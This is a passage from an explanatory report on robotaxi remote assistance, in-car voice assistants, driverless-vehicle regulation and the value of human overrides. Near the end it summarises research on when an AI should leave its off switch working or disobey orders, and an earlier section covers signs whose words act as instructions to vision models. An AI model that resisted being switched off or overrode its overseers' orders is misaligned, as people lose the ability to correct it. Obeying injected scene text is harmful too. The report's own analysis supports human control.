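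The main facts are well supported. The Drive's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* cites dashcam footage of the crash and an acknowledgement by a company executive. Lynk & Co apologised the next day and sent a software update to its cars. Global Times quotes the company's promise that drivers will be able to turn off the headlights only manually while the car is moving. The reports do not establish whether the driver could have restored the lights quickly by hand, or looked for a way to do so.

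The assistant could turn the lights off but, at that moment, could not turn them back on. A safer design would let it turn them on but not off, since lights that come on by mistake at night rarely hurt anyone. Each failed spoken exchange also took time. If the car was travelling at 100 km/h, it would have covered about 140 m in the dark during five seconds of talking.

The fault may affect more than one model. Internet Info Agency reports that the command "Turn off all lights" caused similar trouble in the Zeekr 001, and InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* mentions owners who found possible weaknesses in other brands. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that experts called for physical backups for safety-related controls. None of these reports establishes that a large language model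 was involved, but the crash is still evidence about what any voice system should be allowed to switch off.

### Misunderstood instructions and confident errors

The Lynk & Co driver noticed the mistake, but it is harder to notice when a vehicle appears to follow an instruction and would have done the same without it. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests for this by giving a driving model two different instructions for the same scene, such as passing another vehicle or following it. Both are possible, so a model that responds to language should be able to follow either one.

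The tested models rarely completed both instructions in a pair. In the main simulator, 93.2% of their successes came on one instruction when they failed at the alternative. LMDrive, the best model on single instructions, succeeded 12.24% of the time but never completed a pair. Two other models completed about 1% of pairs. A company that tested its assistant only with instructions that suited the car's usual behaviour would greatly overrate the assistant.

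A model can also misread the scene and still give advice that sounds sensible. In the harbour study, models often missed small cues such as the flag that warns of divers, but sometimes still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which is reasonable advice almost anywhere on the water. A remote human who read only the recommendation could not tell that the model had missed the flag.

Requiring a high confidence score helps only if the score reflects how often the model is right. Ma and colleagues describe their models' scores as uncalibrated, so answers scored 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time. Their car's checks on age and free space are better protection because they do not depend on the model's confidence score. But a check for free space would not catch the error if a model wrongly reported a school bus's stop signal as inactive.

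### Errors that the assistant and the ADS share

An assistant is useful as a second opinion only if it tends to be right when the ADS is wrong. The relevant calculation is:

chance that both are wrong = chance that the ADS is wrong × chance that the assistant is wrong when the ADS is wrong

Suppose that the ADS and the assistant each misread one stop signal in 100. (These figures are invented.) If their errors are unrelated, both misread the same signal once in 10,000 times. If glare or similar training data makes the assistant fail in half the cases where the ADS fails, both are wrong once in 200 times, or 50 times as often. The assistant's accuracy is the same in both examples, so a company cannot find this weakness by testing the assistant alone.

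A human operator may make the same error as the ADS, but has experience from outside the company's training data. An AI assistant may have more in common with the ADS, particularly if one company trains both. The way the assistant receives information can also add to the problem. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, requests from the car with an onboard model could include that model's description of the scene, and a wrong description could steer the cloud model towards the same mistake. It would be safer to have the cloud model interpret the pictures before it sees the onboard model's description, and then compare the two.

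Calling the same model three times and taking a majority vote, as in the harbour study, removes some random variation but does little to help detect a cue that the model nearly always misses. To detect such a cue, the car needs another source of evidence, such as a different sensor, a separately trained model or a person.

Errors also spread differently across a fleet. Seventy human agents make different mistakes, and one agent's wrong answer usually affects one car. If every car relies on copies of one model, a weakness can produce the same wrong answer wherever the same scene occurs, until someone corrects it. The correction can then reach the whole fleet at once, which is much quicker than retraining 70 people.

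### Words in the scene

A vision-language model is useful partly because it can read. In the harbour scenes, it had to understand keep-out signs for vessels. But a camera also picks up advertisements, slogans and deliberately misleading signs, and a model may treat their words as instructions rather than as part of the picture.

A designer can reduce this risk by having the system treat words in the scene like a stranger's hand signals, which may slow or stop the car but should never by themselves release it or cancel a rule. In the harbour design, the model can also choose only from paths that other software has screened, so a misleading sign could make it choose a poor path but not invent a new one.

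### How much speed and capacity does an assistant add?

An AI assistant can be slower to answer than a person. In the harbour study, the model that chose best took about 16 seconds, and a faster one took about seven but chose an acceptable option in only 60% of scenes. In five trials on the water, the team used a slower setting that took about 30 seconds. The Newcastle truck drivers needed six to ten seconds. Newer models may be quicker, but a person who is free to help can already match these times.

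The larger gain is that more vehicles can get an answer at once. In the earlier busy-hour example, the fleet needed 150 operators and had 70. If an assistant resolves four requests in five and passes the rest to people, the fleet needs 30 operators. If the remaining requests are harder and take a minute each instead of 30 seconds, it needs 60, only 10 fewer than it has. In a blackout, the assistant might pass on far more than a fifth of its requests, because every car would face the same unfamiliar problem.

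A company can also use AI to help its remote staff without replacing them. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that examines each vehicle's planned behaviour, explains it to a human operator and scores how urgently the vehicle needs help. It works from compact data messages, which need less bandwidth than video. The scores could help operators deal first with a car that is blocking a whole street, but a wrong score could leave that car at the back of the queue.

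*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) recommends a similar division of work for underwater robots, arguing that in the near term language models are likely to be more useful for diagnosing faults, interpreting data and helping operators replan than for direct control. The recommendation is based on argument rather than experiment, but the car park results support it.

### A stop command that does not pass through the assistant

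An assistant that has misunderstood the situation may also misunderstand an order to stop. The Lynk & Co driver faced this kind of problem when trying to correct the voice system's mistake through the same system. A vehicle that takes commands from an assistant should therefore have a stop command that does not pass through the assistant.

The experiments with real vehicles followed this rule. The Corolla had a safety driver with a brake pedal. On the harbour vessel, the operator's joystick had at least half its full effect during automatic steering, so the first movement took effect immediately, and it gained full authority after a short transition. The simulated car's emergency brake was independent of both models. But none of these teams compared its system with one that lacked the separate override, so there is no measurement of how many accidents the rule prevents. The case for the rule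 rests on the logic of the design and on one crash involving a system that didn't follow it.

A separate stop button must work without the assistant interpreting its signal. The assistant must also be unable to delay or cancel the stop, or to set the car moving again afterwards. For most purposes the signal should go to the ADS, which can look for a place where the car will not block the road. This protects people from a faulty assistant, but protecting them from a faulty ADS would require the separate brake circuit described earlier.

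The rule is also too narrow. The Lynk & Co driver needed headlights, and stopping an unlit car on a dark motorway would have created another danger. People need a way to operate headlights, hazard lights and door releases without going through the assistant, for the same reason they need one for the brakes.

Even a perfect stop command helps only if someone has a reason and enough time to use it. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin was empty. If an automated assistant had given the same wrong answer, no passenger would have been there to press a button, and a remote employee who was not watching would have learned of the mistake afterwards, so only the ADS could have kept the car stopped.

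## What does the law require when the controls are gone?

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, an American carmaker certifies for itself that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a set of numbered rules on brakes, mirrors, glass and other equipment. It does not need the government's approval before it sells a new car, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The states decide whether a driverless service may use their roads. In Europe, an authority normally has to approve a vehicle type before anyone sells it.

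A car without a steering wheel or pedals raises two legal questions in the United States: whether its equipment meets federal standards, and whether a state allows it to carry people with nobody driving.

### Standards written around a foot

FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard for cars that NHTSA published in 1995, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Other standards were also written for vehicles with someone sitting at the front and looking out, so they require wipers, defrosters and mirrors.

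Federal standards require some driving controls but not others. NHTSA confirmed to the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). The brake pedal requirement is the main driving-control rule that blocks a car like Zoox's.

In 2022 NHTSA updated 13 crash-protection standards and added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". The definition, reproduced in the Federal Register (2026), covers a system with which an occupant steers the vehicle or controls its speed by hand or foot, in real time and on a sustained basis. NHTSA now uses it to separate vehicles that need a driver's equipment from those that do not. A touchscreen joystick like the one riders found in the Cybercab might or might not meet this definition, depending on whether an occupant can use it for sustained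 driving. Tesla keeps the joystick locked.

### How a Part 555 exemption works

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. It must show one of four things: that compliance would cause it serious financial hardship, that the exemption would help it test a new safety feature, that the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the 1966 Act.

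Zoox applied on the last of these grounds on 22 August 2025. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) describes the process. The company described its vehicle and safety features, explained which rules the design could not meet, and attached nine appendices. NHTSA sent Zoox more questions, then published the application in March 2026 and gave the public 30 days to comment. Zoox had requested confidentiality for parts of its material, so the public saw redacted versions. The agency received 120 comments.

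This was Zoox's second exemption. The company had earlier certified on its own that the vehicle met federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim in 2023. On 4 August 2025 the agency granted the first exemption, which allowed Zoox to run its vehicles as a demonstration without fares. In a closing notice, NHTSA set one condition, that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicle met all federal standards. The agency then closed the investigation, and Zoox applied for permission to charge fares.

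### The terms of the Zoox exemption

NHTSA (2026) granted the commercial exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers portions of eight standards.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging |
| No. 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing |
| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility |
| No. 135 | Brakes |
| No. 201 | Protection from impacts inside the car |
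| No. 205 | Window glass |
| No. 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash |

According to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026), the waived portions of the last three concern sun visors, limits on scratching and distortion in the windscreen, and the placement of airbag warning labels. Waiving them does not allow Zoox to build a weaker cabin.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the exemption's two years, as NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* confirms. That makes 5,000 in total, not the 2,500 reported in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026). The cap did not constrain Zoox at first, since its fleet had only 105 vehicles that summer. But Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 a year, four times what the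 exemption allows.

Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times. It may not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA also controls the service through Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the driving software matures. The agency can change such terms by public letter and withdraw the exemption if it finds a serious safety problem.

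The location rule addresses part of Senator Markey's complaint about overseas staff, but it binds only Zoox. It makes American remote operators easier for American courts and investigators to reach. However, the Austin school bus case showed that location does not make an operator competent.

### Is the Zoox vehicle as safe as an ordinary car?

NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicle met the exemption's requirements. Morrison, the agency's administrator, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the "equivalent performance requirements" of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. These are separate judgements, because comparing a camera with the mirror it replaces, or measuring how far a car travels after its brakes engage, doesn't show whether the software will brake for a child.

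Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox's application made promises without data. Redactions make this objection hard for outsiders to judge, because NHTSA may have seen evidence that the public did not. They also prevent anyone outside the agency from checking its finding.

Data from other robotaxis would not settle the matter. Most companies do not report how many miles their driverless vehicles cover, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body cited by Funk and O'Neil. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Companies also report many minor collisions that human drivers would not report, so a count of crashes could make robotaxis look worse than they are. Zoox's new reporting duties should help NHTSA judge the service while it runs, but passengers in August 2026 were riding before most of that evidence existed.

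### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to remove the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive. Vehicles that keep manual controls would still need the pedal. Every vehicle would still have to stop within the current distances. For a car without a pedal, the test would use a brake input specified by the manufacturer instead of a measured push on the pedal.

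One reason for the change is that a pedal can be dangerous in a driverless car. Sidley notes that a passenger might press it by accident and override the ADS.

In a car without manual controls, on-board systems would have to activate the brakes. Sidley reads this as ruling out reliance on outside command signals, so the car could not depend on a remote operator to brake. A remote operator might still send a request to stop, which equipment in the car would carry out, but Sidley does not discuss that case. The rule would fit Brettin and colleagues' argument that remote operation should be allowed only where a vehicle can stop safely without it.

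The proposal would also put a brake warning light where people in every seat can see it, so that they can decide whether to use the vehicle. In a footnote, NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop or how the ADS should respond. It plans to address the question through defect investigations for now and performance standards later. If NHTSA adopts the rule in this form, a passenger could learn from the light during a ride that the brakes had failed, but would have no federal right to a stop control.

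NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August, at a law firm's request (NHTSA, 2026). On the last day, the Transportation Trades Department, which represents transport unions in the AFL-CIO federation, asked the agency to withdraw the proposed rule (*TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements*, 2026). NHTSA had not announced a final rule by early December, so the pedal requirement still applies to any car without an exemption.

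The agency is revising other standards in the same way, and says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes. In October it proposed changes to the lighting standard, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). By then it had published proposals for four of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption. It has announced plans for three more, but the eighth, on window glass, was not on its list in July. The October proposal would also standardise optional cyan lamps that show when a car has an ADS, which could help police recognise such cars.

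None of these changes would require tests of how well an ADS drives. Morrison expects the first federal standards for ADS driving performance by the end of the Trump administration. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for developers for the first time since 2017, and remote assistance is one of the topics.

### On what legal basis does the Cybercab operate?

Tesla relies on its own certification that the Cybercab meets every federal standard. When NHTSA cleared Zoox at the end of July, Tesla had not explained how it would get regulatory approval for the car. Levin wrote in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that the Cybercab would need an exemption like Zoox's. Five weeks later Tesla put the car into service in Austin without one, and NHTSA opened its audit.

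Tesla has not shown publicly how a car without a brake pedal satisfies a standard that requires one. It may have an argument about the standard's wording, or about equipment in the car that serves as a control. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable, which suggests that the agency has considered the argument about wording, but it has not announced a conclusion. For now, the Cybercab operates under a certification that NHTSA is questioning but has not rejected.

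The Zoox investigation is the nearest precedent. It lasted more than two years and ended with an exemption. NHTSA let Zoox keep running vehicles once Zoox had dropped its claim of full compliance. Tesla could take the same course. A separate rule that NHTSA issued in July would make this easier, because it lets an exemption cover vehicles already built. NHTSA (2026) accepted comments on that rule until the end of September.

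However, an exemption would suit Tesla less well than it suits Zoox. Tesla intends to mass-produce the Cybercab, and an exemption would limit it to 2,500 cars a year. Tesla has also offered the Cybercab to private buyers near Austin, whereas NHTSA barred Zoox from selling its vehicle to the public. Federal law forbids the sale of a noncompliant car without an exemption, so the outcome of the audit matters even more for private sales than for the taxi service.

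### California and Texas

Even with federal clearance, a robotaxi company can need state permits to operate. Levin reports that Zoox still needed permits from both California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides in the state, which is why its San Francisco service was free while its Las Vegas service charged fares.

California generally follows the federal rules on equipment. Zoox (2025) asked the Commission for relief from inspections of equipment its vehicle does not have. The company argued that state law excuses driverless vehicles from having wipers, mirrors and a horn in the steering wheel if they otherwise comply with federal regulations.

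The state is stricter about what happens on the road. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires each driverless vehicle to have a two-way voice link so emergency crews can speak to a remote human. The company must also keep a telephone line for them. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its vehicles. The DMV's 2026 rules also give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services. At least one San Francisco dispatcher waited far longer than that for Waymo during the blackout.

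A police officer in California can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, officers had nobody to ticket. The notice also goes to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend a permit.

Texas had few rules of its own until recently. Since May 2026, Senate Bill 2807, from 2025, has required a company to obtain state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods without a driver. The company must confirm that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It must also give the state a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to contact the company's support staff, recognise when a car is driving itself and remove it from the road. The statute sets no deadline in seconds for answering a call.

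Texas also requires driverless vehicles to comply with federal safety standards, so the Cybercab's legal status in Austin and Dallas depends on the unresolved question of whether it meets them. If NHTSA rejected Tesla's certification, Texas would have a reason under its own law to reconsider the company's authorisation.

### A named supervisor in Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow cars without a driver, but only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle in service needs a technical supervisor, whom the Act defines as a natural person, so an AI system could help with the supervisor's work but could not hold the post.

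The supervisor does not watch the vehicle all the time. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first reach a minimal risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, and the vehicle still checks it for danger. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

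This is the closest any of these countries comes to specifying in law how remote assistance must be designed. It might not have prevented the error in Austin, though, because a qualified supervisor can also misread a picture and the vehicle's check may not catch the mistake.

A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's qualifications, which include technical training and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. Few companies could staff a large centre with such people cheaply. The rule therefore suits a small number of shuttles better than a fleet that generates thousands of simple queries a day, many of which only require checking that a door is shut.

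Germany has separate rules for remote driving. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows it for a five-year trial period. Whoever steers the car remotely is legally its driver and needs a licence, as they would inside the car, so a company cannot describe that person as merely an adviser.

### Britain's licensed operators and the UN draft

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. When nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee it and has a general responsibility to detect and respond to problems.

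Under the Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if an individual, whether in the front seat or at a remote desk, is watching it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company could not obtain authorisation on the basis that remote staff would catch the car's mistakes in real time, but it could still have them respond to its requests for guidance.

The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including what training an operator's staff need. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small pilot schemes for taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

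UNECE, the UN body behind the cybersecurity regulation discussed earlier, has drafted a regulation on automated driving. Its expert group agreed on the text in January 2026 and sent it to UNECE's vehicle forum for a vote in June. Countries get about six months to consider a new UN regulation before it takes effect, so this one could not have been in force in late 2026. The draft would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a reasoned case that its ADS is safe, and report on how the ADS performs in service. Approval authorities would audit that case and test the vehicle. The regulation would apply in countries that adopt it and leave liability to their own laws.

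### Four questions for each regime

| Regime | May controls be absent? | Must a human be able to stop the vehicle? | What must the remote operator be qualified to do? | Who is liable for a wrong remote instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | With an exemption; Tesla claims compliance without one | No rule yet on how passengers order a stop | No general rule; Zoox's must be in the US | Left to state law |
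| California | If federal rules allow it | Emergency crews must have a voice link to a remote human | Testing rules require a licence for the vehicle's class | Traffic notices go to the manufacturer; courts decide on damages |
| Texas | If federal rules allow it | The vehicle must be able to stop itself if the ADS fails | The statute sets no qualification | The ADS's owner counts as the operator under traffic law; courts decide on damages |
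| Germany | Yes, with approval of the vehicle and its operating area | Yes, the technical supervisor | Judge proposed manoeuvres; technical training and a licence | The vehicle's keeper, and a supervisor or remote driver who was at fault |
| Great Britain | The Act does not require them; vehicle approval is separate | Left to authorisation and licensing rules | Left to licensing rules | The insurer pays first, then may recover the money |
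| UN draft | Intended to cover driverless vehicles | The manufacturer must show that the ADS can stop safely | Left to national law | Left to national law |

### Who answers for a wrong "No"?

Suppose a child had stepped out from behind the school bus in Austin and the Waymo had hit her. The remote agent gave the wrong answer, and the ADS accepted it. The company had designed the question and decided how much weight to give the reply.

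Texas treats the owner of an engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so a ticket for passing the bus would go to the company, not the agent. The child's family would have to seek damages under ordinary state law. They could argue that the agent was careless, which would normally make the employer liable too, or that the product was defective because one mistaken click could release the car. Meeting the federal standards would not protect the company, since the 1966 Act preserves such claims. But to prove their case, the family might need records of the images, the delay and the software's reasoning, all of which the company holds.

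In Germany, the family would not have to resolve this first. A vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody was at fault. For driverless operation, the limit for death and injury is €10 million per accident, twice the normal amount. The keeper must also carry insurance that covers the technical supervisor as well. The keeper or insurer could then claim against the manufacturer if the vehicle had failed to reject a dangerous instruction.

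Britain would reach a similar result through insurance. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer is better placed than a family to demand the company's data. If someone had been steering remotely, the ordinary law on negligent driving would apply, and the family's claim could depend on the distinction between advising and driving that Koopman and the companies dispute.

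## When does a human override make a vehicle safer?

In 2026, a police officer in Austin rightly drove a stopped robotaxi out of the way to let an ambulance through. In the same city, a remote agent's wrong answer sent another robotaxi past a school bus. Whether such overrides make vehicles safer overall depends on how often people get them right or wrong and how much harm follows in each case.

### A test for an override

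Suppose a vehicle makes a choice, such as whether to enter a junction, and a person can override it. Let p be the chance that the vehicle's choice is wrong, d the chance that the person corrects a wrong choice in time, and f the chance that the person overrides a right one. H1 is the harm from an uncorrected wrong choice, and H2 the harm from a mistaken override.

If nobody can intervene, the expected harm is p × H1. If somebody can, it is p × (1 − d) × H1 + (1 − p) × f × H2. The override therefore reduces expected harm when:

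p × d × H1 > (1 − p) × f × H2

In this invented example, people correct half of the vehicle's wrong choices (d = 0.5) and spoil one in 10,000 of its right ones (f = 0.0001), and a wrong choice does equal harm whether the vehicle or a person makes it. If the vehicle is wrong once in 1,000 times, it makes 10,000 wrong choices in 10 million. People correct 5,000 of them and spoil about 1,000 right ones, so the override makes the vehicle safer. If the vehicle is wrong only once in 10,000 times, people correct 500 wrong choices but still spoil about 1,000 right ones, so the override makes it less safe. The break-even point is about one error in 5,000 choices.

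A human override that protects passengers from poor software can endanger them once the software improves, if people are no more skilled than before and make just as many mistaken overrides.

### Help on request and the stop button

A vehicle's error rate varies widely between situations. When a car requests help because its software is unsure, its choice might be wrong one time in five. With d still at 0.5 and equal harms, human overrides would then do more good than harm as long as people wrongly overrode fewer than one in eight of the car's right choices. People can therefore make a car safer by helping on request, even if their error rate would be too high for someone who could take the wheel at any time.

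For some questions, though, it is unreasonable to assume that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. In the school bus case, the car had correctly stopped, so the agent's "No" was a mistaken override. If passing the bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, people can make only about one such mistake in 8,000 before their overrides do more harm than good. Help on request also doesn't correct errors that the car fails to detect.

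A mistaken override usually does less harm (H2) with a stop button than with a steering wheel. Wrongly grabbing the wheel at speed may send the vehicle into another car, while wrongly pressing a stop button in a quiet street mostly causes a delay. Suppose a mistaken stop does a hundredth of the harm of an uncorrected error. In the example where the vehicle is wrong once in 10,000 times, the 1,000 mistaken stops then do as much harm as ten uncorrected errors, and people prevent 500. A stop button can't correct every error that a wheel can, but even if it prevented only 100, it would prevent more harm than it caused.

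### When stopping is the dangerous choice

That advantage depends on where the vehicle stops. On a railway crossing, in a smoky tunnel or in a fast motorway lane, a mistaken stop may do as much harm as the error the passenger feared. If the harms are equal, the button does more harm than good.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, because a pilot or an automatic system must keep it stable. She thought manual shutdown was usable only if the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build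 the process.

A robotaxi is easy to shut down at the kerb, but on a motorway it is more like the aircraft until it reaches the shoulder. Letting the automated driving system (ADS) choose where to stop, as the Cybercab's Stop button does, lowers H2 but also lowers d, because the software that made the error has to carry out the correction. A separate brake circuit raises both. One compromise would be to brake immediately at low speed, when a following driver can easily stop too, and at high speed to have the ADS look for a safer place to stop.

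### Why people are poor monitors

The test treats d as a fixed number, but d tends to fall as the software improves. People who have watched a system work correctly for weeks stop expecting it to fail. If the vehicle makes errors a tenth as often and the person watching is a tenth as likely to catch an error, the benefit of the override falls to a hundredth of what it was, while mistaken overrides may continue as before.

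Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. Much of what remains is watching for rare faults, which people do badly. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

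Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills decline without practice, and handling a fault often takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in suddenly can't prepare this way. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

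Remote assistance avoids the half-hour problem because the car alerts the operator, but the operator still starts without knowing what just happened. Remote drivers in the Newcastle truck trial needed six to ten seconds. Koopman thinks ten seconds may be enough for many drivers to take the wheel on an empty, straight highway, but a driver called into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute. Those longer times are his estimates, not measurements.

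People can be useful even though they are bad at monitoring. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on Bainbridge to argue that designers too often treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove. Procedures, training and automation rarely work without people who adapt them to circumstances. This argument has little bearing on whether someone can catch a software error within a second, but it is more relevant to a firefighter who has to improvise when a car blocks the entrance to a burning building.

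### The safety driver in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a human override on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat, with a working steering wheel and pedals. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

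| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
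| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout.

Each time the ADS changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it expected the safety driver to step in if the danger was real. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking that the ADS allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake that hard to reduce the impact.

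In terms of the override test, Uber had designed the car as if d were close to 1. The company had also removed a second employee from its test cars and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have revealed inattention. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that a standard car with those systems might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

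The case supports much of what Bainbridge wrote, including her warning that very fast failures need an automatic response. It fits her half-hour limit less well, because the ADS had been driving for only about 19 minutes and the safety driver was watching something else, rather than trying to watch the road and failing. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

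An attentive driver could still have used the car's controls to avoid the collision. The pedestrian was within such a driver's normal field of view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the investigators calculated that braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The Tempe crash therefore shows that working controls do not protect anyone if the person using them is not paying attention, but it gives no reason to think that the same car would have been safer without them. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car, monitored attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking system on and let its own ADS brake to soften a collision.

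### When should a machine let a person stop it?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, AI researchers Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a more abstract version of this problem. They asked when a machine that serves a person has reason to leave its off switch working. The machine tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

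Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth zero, and let π(U) be the chance that the person allows it. The machine's reason to wait, compared with its next best choice, is:

Δ = average of [π(U) × U] − the larger of (average of U) and 0

Suppose a car is waiting to pull out, and its software estimates a 90% chance that doing so is safe. Pulling out is worth 10 if it is safe and −50 if it is not, so acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the car waits for a person who always decides correctly, it scores 10 when pulling out is safe and 0 when it is not, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Such a person can only improve the result, because their decision to stop the car adds information the software did not have.

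Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not going is safe. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting at once if e is below about 36%. If the software instead estimates a 99% chance that going is safe, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. This limit falls as the software's estimate rises, and at 100% waiting is as good as acting at once only if the person never makes a mistake. This comparison is the override test again, with d = 1 − e, f = e, H1 = 50 and H2 = 10.

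Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch", because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is as good as anyone's.

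This result is dangerous because software can fail to recognise a hazard and still report high confidence. By this logic, it would then have the least reason to defer to a human just when it most needed correction. A designer who wants the benefit of an off switch has to make sure that the software's uncertainty is realistic, or keep the switch outside the software's control.

The game also lets its human take as long as necessary, whereas the Tempe driver had about a second once the ADS had recognised the emergency. Its main model of human error assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, but drivers may err mostly in emergencies, because the stakes are high and they have no time to think.

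### Should a vehicle obey an order it disagrees with?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, the second robot does better on average, though it must sometimes disobey to do so. In the paper's two examples with self-driving cars, a car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

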